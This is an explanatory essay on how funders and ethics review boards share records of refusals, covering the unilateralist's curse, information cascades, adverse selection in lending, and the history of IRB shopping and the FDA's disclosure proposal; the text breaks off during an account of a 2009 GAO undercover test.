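# How funders share information so that one lenient funder does not back a dangerous project

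## Why one approval is enough

Many research projects, charities and new organisations depend on grants from funders such as foundations, government agencies, development banks, private donors and regrantors (individuals who decide how to give away part of a larger funder's money). Most funders judge applications on their own, and one funder's refusal doesn't bind the others, so a project that nine funders consider dangerous can go ahead with money from a tenth. Institutions in research ethics, biosecurity, export licensing and development aid have set up arrangements to prevent this, many of which share information about refusals or misconduct among decision-makers. The few funders of AI safety work, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, face the same problem.

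### How a refused project finds money

Reviewers normally assess a written proposal, and a panel or programme officer then decides whether to fund it. After a refusal, the applicant can revise the proposal and resubmit it, or take it to another funder. Some applicants apply to several funders at once. Decullier and Chapuis (2006), in *Impact of funding on biomedical research*, surveyed 114 investigators who had applied to one funding committee. A third of them (38) had applied to other funders at the same time, and 30 of these got money from those other funders.

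Refusal stops many projects. *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* (Decullier, Huot and Chapuis, 2014) followed up clinical research projects that had sought money from a French hospital programme in 2000. Of the projects that won a grant, 90% started, compared with 40% of those the programme refused. Among the 279 refused projects whose investigators replied, 36 won money from another year's round of the same programme and 37 found it elsewhere. Investigators whose projects never began most often blamed a lack of funding.

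Jacob and Lefgren (2011) examined all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, which they consider consistent with unsuccessful applicants moving to another source. Some applicants also succeed by reapplying to the same funder. According to *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications*, 81% of first-time NIH applicants whose proposal a panel had discussed but not funded resubmitted it, and about half eventually got their grant.

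These studies concern ordinary medical research and do not suggest that the refused projects were dangerous. They do show that projects refused by one funder often go ahead with money from another. However, a single approval is enough only if it pays for the whole project. In the survey by Decullier and Chapuis, only 39% of investigators said that their funding from all sources covered all their costs. One willing funder is enough for a cheap project, but an expensive one may need several to agree.

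### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the general problem. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

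The model assumes that any of several actors can take an action, whatever the others think. All of them want the common good, and the action has the same value whoever takes it. Nobody knows that value, so each actor estimates it separately, with random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the group still acts too often. This is because the action happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates tends to exceed the true value. Adding actors makes the overestimate larger.

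For funders, let *q* be the chance that one funder approves a particular harmful project by mistake, which is a false approval. That funder refuses with probability 1 − *q*. If *n* funders judge independently, all of them refuse with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one approves is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose every funder is careful and wrongly approves a dangerous project only 5% of the time. The chance that the project gets money is then 23% with five funders, 40% with ten, and 64% with twenty. These figures assume that the applicant keeps asking until someone agrees, so they count only the funders the applicant approaches, which will often be fewer than the number that exist.

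The value of *q* depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors people make in estimating it. If the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a single funder misjudges the project about 16% of the time, and with only four funders the chance of at least one approval reaches one half. If the harm is twice as large, a single funder misjudges it about 2% of the time, and with five funders the chance of at least one approval is about 11%. Clearly terrible proposals are therefore seldom approved. The curse is worst for projects that are mildly harmful or whose harm could be great but is very hard to estimate.

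Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. Funders read the same papers and consult many of the same experts, so their mistakes overlap. If the overlap were complete, all twenty funders would make the same decision, and the chance that at least one approves a harmful project would stay at 5%. Partial overlap can be described with a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial. In this model, some harmful projects look attractive to nearly every funder and most look bad to nearly every funder, but the average approval rate is still 5%. If the correlation between any two funders' decisions is 0.3, the chance of at least one approval is 14% with five funders, 20% with ten and 25% with twenty.

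A correlation of about that size is plausible, though the evidence concerns merit, not harm. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* cites a comparison of two similar review processes that judged the same 248 proposals. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The literature review in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) also describes agreement between grant reviewers as typically modest, whatever the discipline, scheme or country. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found that 53 of the 239 proposals the Swiss National Science Foundation turned down in four sections of one call had at least one reviewer who had voted above the funding line.

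Overlap in funders' judgments makes a lenient outlier rarer, but it also makes a second opinion less useful, because a like-minded colleague may make the same mistake.

### Adverse selection

A similar problem arises in bank lending. Broecker's *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (1990) models a market in which each bank runs its own imperfect test on loan applicants. As the number of banks grows, the share of applicants who pass at least one test rises, and the average creditworthiness of those who pass falls.

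*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer 1997; journal version 1998) models how refusals change the pool of loan applicants. Borrowers are either good or bad, and they try banks in random order until one lends to them. Banks can't tell first-time applicants from those whom other banks have refused. If 80 of 100 borrowers are good and each bank's test is right nine times in ten, the first bank lends to 72 good borrowers and 2 bad ones, and refuses 8 good and 18 bad. If a second bank saw only those 26 people and used an equally accurate test, it would lend to about 7 good borrowers and 2 bad ones. Bad borrowers would make up 20% of its loans, compared with less than 3% at the first bank. Each further refusal cuts the ratio of good to bad borrowers among those still looking by a factor of nine.

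The second bank suffers from adverse selection, meaning that its applicants are worse because other banks have already taken the better ones. A new bank is especially exposed because it faces a backlog of people whom every established bank has refused. Shaffer tested this prediction on the records of US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995. In their third to sixth years, new banks wrote off loans at roughly double the rate of mature banks. Inexperience might explain some of the gap, although regulators require new banks to open with experienced staff in key posts.

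Shaffer also compared about 2,900 mature banks across more than 300 US metropolitan areas. Banks with more local rivals wrote off more of their commercial loans. The number of rivals had no clear effect on write-offs of consumer loans. Consumer lenders use the same credit bureaus, which keep shared records of borrowers' histories. The difference in write-offs is consistent with shared information protecting lenders, but other differences between the types of loan, such as collateral, could also explain it.

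In the model, if twenty banks each run a separate test that is 90% accurate, a bad borrower has an 88% chance of fooling at least one. If all twenty relied on a single common test, the borrower would get one chance instead of twenty, so the test would need to be right only 53% of the time to produce the same rate of loan losses. This comparison makes the common test look better than it is, because a test that inaccurate would also turn away nearly half of the good borrowers. When most borrowers are good, banks may make more profit with separate tests than with a common one of about the same accuracy.

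A lenient funder is harder to correct than a lenient bank. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, and it bears the loss. The harm from a bad grant may fall on strangers years later, and the funder may never connect it to the grant. But funders also refuse many sound projects because the money has run out or the subject does not fit, so the projects they refuse need not be as bad, as a group, as the borrowers that banks refuse. How much the next funder can infer from a refusal depends on the reason for it.

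### The case for many funders

Being able to try several funders makes a project more likely to be funded, whether it is harmful or good. If one funder makes a false refusal, turning down a project that would have done net good, the applicant can still get approval from another. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining fallible judges. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either of two judges approves it, while in a hierarchy both must approve. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones, so neither is better in general.

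One approval out of two should be enough unless the projects the funders disagree about do more harm than good on average, in which case both funders should have to approve. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of applications are good and 5% harmful, and that each funder approves half of the good ones and 5% of the harmful ones. Under the condition that Sah and Stiglitz derive, requiring only one approval remains the better rule until the average harmful project does 100 times as much harm as the average good project does good.

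The table extends the illustration to larger numbers of funders. It gives the chance that at least one of them approves.

| Funders | Harmful project, independent judgements | Harmful project, correlation 0.3 | Good project, independent judgements | Good project, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 97% | 85% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 99.9% | 92% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | over 99.9% | 96% |

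If funders judge projects independently, five of them together will find nearly all the good projects. Adding more funders then brings little benefit, while the chance that at least one wrongly approves a project keeps rising. Going from one funder to five is worthwhile unless the average harm is more than about 50 times the average benefit. Going from five to ten stops being worthwhile once the average harm is a little over three times the average benefit.

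Very rare cases can determine averages of this kind. If a typical harmful project does as much harm as a typical good one does good, but one harmful project in a thousand is a catastrophe 100,000 times as bad, the average harm is about 101 times the typical gain. That is enough to reverse the conclusion even for two funders, provided that they are no better at spotting the catastrophe than at spotting lesser harms. An equally rare and large success among the good projects would restore the original conclusion. How many funders should decide alone therefore depends largely on whether the worst outcomes in a field are bigger than the best ones. The case for many independent funders is strong where a bad project merely wastes money, but much weaker for work that could start an epidemic.

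Sah and Stiglitz proved in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) that the best number of independent decision-makers rises as the pool of projects improves. In Shaffer's data, metropolitan areas with more banks had faster growth in household income despite the heavier loan losses. We cannot tell from the data whether the extra lending caused the growth, but the losses evidently did not prevent it.

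Some funders want one enthusiastic reviewer to be able to overrule the rest. Since 2017 Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a "golden ticket" that guarantees funding for one proposal. Wang tested the reasoning behind this on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, using later citations as the measure of success. Picking papers with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as choosing at random, while picking those with the best average score did clearly better. Citations to conference papers are very different from the effects of grants, and the test did not measure harm. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a single supporter usually sees something the others have missed. Having many funders does rescue good projects, but perhaps mainly by giving each project more chances.

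Bostrom and colleagues consider the broader objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone on the whole and remarks that people tend to invoke the curse to hold somebody else back. In reply to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that acting alone may have done good only because other pressures, such as deference to authority, held people back too much. Grant review may be one such pressure. Wang cites a systematic review of 105 studies which concluded that the clearest documented effect of grant peer review is a bias against innovative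 work. Where that bias is strong, a few lenient funders may bring total funding closer to the right level, and a rule that made every funder defer to the most cautious would move it further away.

### What funders can do about it

A funder can correct for the curse without speaking to other funders by raising its threshold for approval. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone funder should proceed on any estimate above zero. With two funders, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. This requires each funder to know roughly how many others could approve the project, and it gives little protection against a funder that has never heard of the problem.

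Giving every funder a veto would protect against a lenient funder, but the most pessimistic estimate would then decide, and good projects would go unfunded too often. Bostrom and colleagues found that a majority vote among five actors came close to the result that perfect knowledge would give. Independent funders rarely vote, though, and most of what they and other decision-makers have tried is more modest.

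The simplest step is to make applicants disclose earlier refusals. Funders can also keep a shared record of the applications they have turned down, called a refusal register. They may add a no-undercut rule, which requires a participating funder to consult whoever refused an application before approving an essentially identical one. Development banks share exclusion lists of people and firms they have barred for misconduct. Some projects in dangerous biology must pass a second screening for risk, separate from the ordinary review of merit. Several funders can also review an application jointly and reach a single decision, or agree in advance that none of them will fund a certain kind of work.

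## What a refusal tells the next funder

Disclosure rules and refusal registers let a funder know that somebody else has already turned down an application. Many refusals have nothing to do with harm, so the funder also needs to know the reason.

People often treat a refusal as bad news without knowing the reason for it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on how people learn from each other's choices. One study it cites found that patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. In field experiments, employers took a gap in a job history as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant.

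### Refusals with and without a reason

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to apply by counting. In an invented example, 1,000 projects apply to a funder, and 100 of them (10%) are harmful. The funder refuses 90% of the harmful projects and 70% of the harmless ones, which makes 90 harmful and 630 harmless refusals. If a second funder knows only that a project was refused, the chance that it is harmful is 90 in 720, or 12.5%. The increase from 10% is hardly enough to change a decision.

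Suppose the first funder also keeps harm flags, which are records of projects it refused because it expected harm. It flags 60% of the 100 harmful projects and, by mistake, 2% of the 900 harmless ones. That makes 60 correct flags and 18 mistaken ones, so a flag raises the chance of harm to 60 in 78, or 77%.

The general rule is

odds of harm after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if harmful ÷ chance of the evidence if harmless).

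The ratio in brackets measures the strength of the evidence. For a bare refusal it is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. For a flag it is 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or 30. Fourteen funders would have to refuse a project independently, without giving reasons, to provide as much evidence of harm as one flag.

Flags also change what a funder can infer from the other refusals. In the example, the first funder refuses 30 harmful and 612 harmless projects without flagging them, so fewer than 5% of these are harmful. Anyone who knows that this funder flags dangerous projects should find an unflagged refusal slightly reassuring. A register that doesn't separate flagged from unflagged refusals loses nearly all of the useful information.

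The 77% figure is sensitive to the assumptions. If only 1% of projects are harmful, the same flag raises the chance of harm to just 23%, because mistaken flags outnumber correct ones. A flag is also less informative when the funder does not use flags sparingly. If 10% of projects are harmful but the funder flags 10% of harmless projects instead of 2%, perhaps because its staff fear blame for missing a danger, the chance is 40%.

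The second funder will normally do its own review. If that review is as accurate as the first funder's, makes independent errors and finds nothing to flag, the chance of harm falls from 77% to 58%. It would take four such clean reviews to bring the chance below the original 10%. A funder that sees no danger in a flagged project therefore has good reason to doubt its own view, and will usually learn more by asking what worried the first funder. If the worry was an unsafe laboratory, for example, the applicant may since have moved the work to a safer one.

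### Information cascades

Several refusals are strong evidence only if the funders reached them separately. A funder that knows about earlier refusals may follow them and ignore its own evidence, in which case its refusal adds nothing. Economists call a run of identical decisions made this way an information cascade.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone has private information, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people then receive a hint that B is better, but the one person whose hint favours A happens to choose first. The second person sees that choice, which cancels out her own hint, so she falls back on the initial odds and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is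 in the same position she was. All 100 people end up in A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better. Each person behaves sensibly, but by joining the crowd withholds information from the people further back. Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) illustrates informational cascades with an example similar to grant-making. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it too, and should lean further after learning of two rejections. Only rejections can build up into a cascade, because one acceptance ends the process, and the same is true of a project that needs just one funder.

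In the simpler case, every funder gives a verdict, whatever the others decide. Assume that a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and that each funder has private evidence that is right two times in three. The funders decide in turn, seeing all the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. When the total evidence is balanced, each follows its own evidence.

Under these rules the first two funders always follow their own evidence. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third funder starts afresh. If they agree, the third funder has two pieces of evidence on one side and at most one on the other, so it copies them, as does everyone after it. The chance that a pair of funders are both right is 4/9, and the chance that they are both wrong is 1/9. The share of runs that settle on the wrong answer is therefore

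(1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

Runs go wrong one time in five, which is less often than a funder judging alone, who is wrong one time in three. But adding more funders does not help, because the later ones contribute no evidence. On average, a run draws on the evidence of fewer than four funders, however long it gets. If 21 funders pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 6% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which makes the second verdict less informative. Under that assumption, two runs in seven go wrong with evidence of the same quality.

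The results are different when one approval is enough and the applicant keeps asking until someone agrees. The table assumes that there are up to eleven funders, that the quality of evidence is the same as before, and that a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good.

| Arrangement | Harmful projects that get money | Good projects that get none |
|---|---|---|
| Funders do not see earlier refusals | 99% | almost none |
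| Funders see earlier refusals but not the evidence | 56% | 11% |
| Funders see earlier refusals and the evidence | 65% | 2% |
| Funders pool all their evidence first, and the majority decides | 12% | 12% |
| Any one refusal blocks the project | almost none | 99% |

A record of refusals considerably limits the unilateralist's curse, even without reasons. After two refusals every later funder also refuses, so the applicant has two chances instead of eleven. However, a good project also goes unfunded if the first two funders misjudge it. If funders share their evidence, most of these good projects get funded, because later favourable evidence can outweigh the early doubts. A few more harmful projects also get funded, because the applicant can keep trying until the favourable evidence happens to offset the unfavourable. Pooling produces the fewest errors overall because the funders gather all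 the evidence before anyone pays.

### Keeping judgements separate

Funders can also prevent cascades by forming their views before they look at anyone else's. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. In the example where every funder gives a verdict, the share of wrong runs falls from 20% to 14% if the first five funders record their judgements blind, and to 10% if the first ten do. The early funders need not give up the information in the register, because they can write down a judgement and then open the register before deciding.

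The order of decisions also matters. If the best-informed person in the model decides first, everyone else follows, and the group never benefits from what the others know. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may be better for the least accurate people to go first, although they find it hard to see how such an order would arise on its own. A large funder with expert staff could create a similar order by holding back its verdict until smaller funders have recorded theirs.

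Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on little evidence. In one calculation, Bikhchandani and colleagues let 1,000 people decide in turn, each with private evidence that is right three times in four, and 81% of runs settled on the right answer. Adding an average of one piece of public evidence per run raised this to 86%, and adding ten raised it to 98%, though each piece was no more informative than one person's private evidence. Any new evidence helps once a cascade has begun, but a weak public hint before the first decision can leave some people worse off because it makes the early decisions less informative. A vague warning about an applicant could have this effect if it circulates before anyone has reviewed the project.

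### Cascades in the laboratory

In a typical cascade experiment, each participant receives a private clue about which of two states is true, sees the guesses of earlier participants and then guesses. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments. The average participant went against her own clue only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, participants did so just 44% of the time.

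Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker had, using a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the clues from the data, whereas they used the true accuracy, which the participants knew. On this measure, people followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned. When their own clue was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time and earned 93% of what was possible. Huck and Oechssler (1999) report in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* that a simple rule of following one's own clue explained their data better than Bayes' rule.

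This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps those who decide later, because it keeps adding private evidence to the record. People may be less stubborn when they can gain from agreeing. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) rewarded conformity in one version of the experiment and observed substantial cascades. A programme officer who expects criticism for backing a project that others refused has a similar incentive to conform.

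Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, compared the value of seeing other people's evidence with the value of seeing their decisions. Their 606 participants tried to work out whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, each participant guessed and then saw one ball drawn from the urn. Some participants saw only their own balls. Others, mostly in groups of eight, also saw the past guesses of the other group members, the balls those members had seen, or both.

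People who saw both the balls and other people's guesses did better than those who saw only the balls, even though the guesses contained no additional information about the urn. They relied on the guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, which suggests they benefited from other people's counting. People who saw only the guesses also did better than those who saw nothing. These results count against a rule that funders should never look at each other's decisions.

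Groups of eight did better than groups of four when the evidence was public, but the two sizes did equally well when people could see only guesses. If funders behave similarly, a register that lists only refusals will gain little from new members, while one that also gives reasons will keep improving as it grows. But funders' evidence is much messier than the coloured balls in the study, and funders rarely know how accurate it is.

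People can also badly misread other people's decisions. Agranov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people at a time guessed after seeing the guesses of previous groups. Correct reasoning sometimes required going against those guesses, which participants rarely did. On average, they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

### When every flag is a veto

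A group of funders might go further and agree that a flag from any member blocks a project. This would stop nearly every harmful project, but mistaken flags would add up. If each of ten funders independently flags 2% of harmless projects, the share of harmless projects that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%.

Of the 1,000 invented projects, the rule would block nearly all of the 100 harmful ones and about 165 of the 900 harmless ones, so more than 60% of the blocked projects would be harmless.

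Bostrom and colleagues treat one member's power to block a group's action as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest difference of opinion about the common good.

When many funders review each project, requiring two flags spares most of the harmless projects that a single flag would block. With ten reviewers, only 1.6% of harmless projects would get two flags, while more than 99% of harmful ones would. With three reviewers, a two-flag rule would stop only 65% of harmful projects, compared with 94% for a single flag. The single-flag rule would also block about 6% of harmless projects, but a small group may reasonably prefer it if the possible harm is severe. If funders tend to make the same mistakes,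 a single-flag veto blocks fewer harmless projects but also catches fewer harmful ones.

A no-undercut rule is milder because it requires only consultation, so a mistaken flag usually leads to a conversation and doesn't stop the project. But an overconfident funder can hear the concerns and approve the project anyway.

### Pooling, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways of countering the unilateralist's curse. In the first, everyone who could act pools their data and reasoning. This was one of the best strategies in their five-actor simulations, but it requires the most communication. Funders may not know who else is considering a project, and the details may be dangerous to share.

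Funders may still disagree after pooling their information. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree, but real funders start from different beliefs. People often keep disagreeing about a project after thorough briefing and discussion.

The second remedy is for each funder to trust its own judgement less by raising its threshold for approval. The idea comes from auctions, where the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). A careful bidder therefore works out what the item would be worth if everyone else had valued it less, and bids accordingly. A funder can likewise ask how good a project would be if every other funder had judged it harmful, and approve it only if it still seems worthwhile.

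Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation well, partly because a project's value is seldom given as a single number. Shared records of refusals make it easier, because the funder has to guess fewer of the other funders' judgments. To avoid counting the same doubts twice, a funder that has already accounted for the actual refusals should discount only for the funders that have not yet judged the project.

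The third remedy is to defer. The funder keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as always letting the tallest person decide, did nearly as well as the best discount in the simulations, because the result no longer depended on whoever was most optimistic. But this rule offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, and few groups would accept it. They might more readily defer to existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. Where a vote is impractical, each funder can imagine one and approve the project only if it expects that most of the others would. This helps somewhat even if people overestimate how many others agree with them, provided that the most enthusiastic ones know they are unusually optimistic.

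Funders that defer to a vote must decide who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake a project because they once judged it harmful and stopped developing the means to carry it out. A vote among the funders active in a field could therefore be skewed, since those that left because they thought the work was dangerous would have no say. The people a project might harm would have no say either. There is also an argument for excluding a funder that intends to go ahead whatever the result, because it would influence the others without accepting any limit on itself.

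Another objection is that people may already defer enough. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), suggests that an instinct to conform might correct for the curse, in which case a deliberate rule would overcorrect. In experiments that paid people for accuracy, participants instead relied too heavily on their own evidence. But Hung and Plott observed cascades when they rewarded conformity, which is a reason to take the objection seriously in organisations where dissent is penalised.

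Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scientists were too reluctant to act alone when scholars deferred to the Church, but that little or none of this reluctance may remain now that scientists win prizes for originality. The claim that it has faded is less convincing for funders, because grant review is biased against innovative work. That bias is a good reason for funders to defer to another funder's refusal only when someone has flagged the project as harmful.

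Deference can also start a cascade if nobody records the opinions behind it. Suppose a funder likes a project but refuses it out of respect for an earlier flag. The register now shows two refusals, and a third funder may count them as two independent judgements. To prevent this, the second funder should record that its review was favourable and that it refused only because of the flag.

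## Making applicants disclose earlier refusals

The simplest way for a funder to learn about earlier refusals is to ask the applicant. In 2002, US regulators considered requiring applicants to disclose them for medical research, but dropped the idea in 2006. The European Union requires this disclosure for clinical trials of medicines.

### Ethics review and IRB shopping

In the United States, a clinical trial of an experimental drug or medical device cannot begin until an institutional review board (IRB) has approved it. An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other link to the institution. It checks that the risks to participants are as small as possible and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. It can approve a study, ask for changes or refuse it.

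Most institutional review boards (IRBs) belong to hospitals or universities, but some are independent businesses. They approve studies rather than fund them, but a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a study) can often choose among boards, much as an applicant chooses among funders. "IRB shopping" usually means taking a study to a second board after an unfavourable review without disclosing that review.

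*IRBs*, a report by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), drew official attention to the practice in June 1998. The office, which investigates the department's programmes, had "heard of a few situations" in which dissatisfied sponsors or researchers had switched boards in this way. It recommended requiring sponsors and researchers to tell a board about any prior review. The office did not claim that the practice was widespread, but board members had told its staff that they felt vulnerable because they might not know about earlier reviews.

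Commercial pressure made the concern more plausible. Independent boards often completed a first review in little more than a week, while academic boards rarely finished one within a month. In comments on a draft of the report, Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that a for-profit board had every incentive to approve a study that another had refused, because it would lose business if it became known as strict. Even so, the independent boards' association supported a duty to disclose.

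The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the HHS agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, pointed to an existing rule that required sponsors of device studies to give a board accurate information on request, but that rule helps only boards that ask. In May 2000 the HHS Office of Inspector General told Congress that HHS had enacted few of the reforms the office had recommended two years earlier.

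### Designing a disclosure rule

The FDA took up the recommendation in *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), a notice that invites public comment and sets out the choices any disclosure rule involves.

The duty to disclose could fall only on whoever sought the earlier review, or also on other people who know about it. In the FDA's example, two investigators use the same study plan and a board refuses one of them. The other investigator and the sponsor may each hear of the refusal. If only the refused investigator had to disclose it, the sponsor could continue the study with the other investigator, and the next board would not find out.

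A second board may also learn of a refusal after it has approved the study. The FDA suggested that the news might still be useful then, because boards review ongoing studies periodically. It might also be useful to a funder that pays a grant in instalments.

Choosing which board decisions applicants must disclose is harder. A board may refuse a study outright, approve it with conditions, ask for major changes or call for further review, and the FDA thought any of these could count as unfavourable. A rule covering only outright refusals would be easy to avoid, since a sponsor could withdraw a study once the board's comments turned hostile. But if sponsors had to disclose every request for changes, they would file a great many disclosures about sound studies.

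The FDA also asked whether sponsors should disclose approvals. Many trials run at several hospitals, each of which may have its own board. If nine boards approve a study and one refuses it, a tenth hospital's board that hears only about the refusal will think worse of the study than it should. But news of any earlier decision, favourable or not, could start an information cascade. The FDA worried that such news might lead later boards to make a "defensive" copy of the decision, especially if the first board belonged to a famous institution.

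Boards can avoid simply copying an earlier decision if they know the reasons for it. Suppose one board refuses a study because a member knows of animal experiments that suggest a danger the consent form understates. A second board without that expertise would benefit greatly from hearing this, but would learn little from the refusal alone. The FDA also considered requiring information about the first board's members and their expertise. It noted that boards did not generally have to record why they approved a study, so a rule that covered approvals would create new paperwork.

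The last difficulty is enforcement. The Inspector General had recommended that sponsors inform boards, but not that they inform the FDA. Without its own record of earlier reviews, the FDA would struggle to detect a sponsor that failed to disclose them. It asked for suggestions and for alternatives to disclosure. US regulators later adopted one alternative, a single ethics review for all the sites of a study, for much federally funded research.

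One small area of US research, emergency studies that enrol patients too ill to consent, already had a disclosure rule, which the notice did not mention. The rule dates from 1996 and appears in *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. A board that refuses such a study must promptly send its findings in writing to the investigator and the sponsor. The sponsor must then pass them to the FDA, to its own investigators and to every other board that has reviewed, or is reviewing, the same study or a "substantially equivalent" one by that sponsor. A matching rule, also in the eCFR, requires drug sponsors to watch for such refusals.

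The emergency rule therefore settles most of the questions in the notice. The sponsor must disclose only refusals, give the reasons for them, and also inform boards that have already approved the study. The rule also makes concealment easier to detect, because the board that refused must keep its findings for at least three years after a study ends and let the FDA inspect them. An inspector could compare those findings with what the sponsor sent to the FDA. The rule was still in force in August 2026, so such a duty is at least workable on a small scale.

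### Why the FDA dropped the proposal

The article *Under scrutiny* quotes several comments the FDA received. Robert Nelson, who chaired the ethics committees at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, believed IRB shopping was a significant problem and might be widespread. His board had recently refused two studies, one of which was now running at other institutions. He had no assurance that their boards knew about his board's concerns.

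Two executives at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline replied that nobody had produced substantive evidence of a problem. Stacey Berg, who chaired the boards at Baylor College of Medicine, argued that each board must review every study completely, so it gains nothing from learning that another board has approved the study. But even careful boards make mistakes, and a sponsor that can keep applying to new boards needs only one to approve its study by mistake.

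The American Society of Gene Therapy had a different worry, that if a board knowingly approved a study another board had refused and a participant was harmed, the refusal might be used against the approving board in court. Fear of lawsuits could make boards treat any disclosed refusal, even a mistaken one, as a veto.

FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) announced that the agency was withdrawing the proposal. Most of the 55 comments reported little or no first-hand knowledge of IRB shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many commenters expected that sharing information would greatly increase the boards' work, particularly for studies at several sites, and some feared delays. The HHS office that protects research participants also had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly in research that HHS conducted or supported. The FDA concluded that IRB shopping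 either did not occur or was not a big enough problem to justify a rule.

The evidence for that conclusion was weak. A board is unlikely to notice shopping if nobody tells it about earlier refusals, which was the problem the proposed rule addressed. Suppose a board reviews 300 new studies a year, three of which have already been refused elsewhere, and it hears by chance about one in ten of those refusals. It will learn of a case about once every three years, so most of its members could truthfully report little first-hand knowledge of shopping. Sponsors would know how often they switched boards, but they had little reason to volunteer the information.

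A better test would have been to collect a sample of refused studies from many boards and check whether other boards later approved them. The withdrawal notice doesn't describe any such search. Nelson's letter and the Inspector General's report also make it hard to believe that shopping never occurred, although Nelson's example is ambiguous. Other hospitals may have been taking part in the same trial all along, in which case their boards approved a study that his refused, but nobody was shopping for a lenient board. Either way, the other boards may have lacked useful information.

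The concern about workload was better founded. The Inspector General's staff had visited boards whose latest meetings lasted about two and a half hours and covered, on average, 18 new studies, 9 fast-track reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm to participants. If a study had ten sites, each with its own board, and every board had to notify all the others, that study would generate 90 messages. A duty to disclose only refusals would create far fewer. The FDA could have considered a narrower rule, such as extending the emergency rule to other high-risk studies, but the withdrawal notice does not discuss one.

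### The 2009 undercover test

Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested how easily a dangerous study could win approval. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009), the study plan was to pour a litre of liquid into the patient's abdomen. The investigators had modelled the device on a real product that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections.

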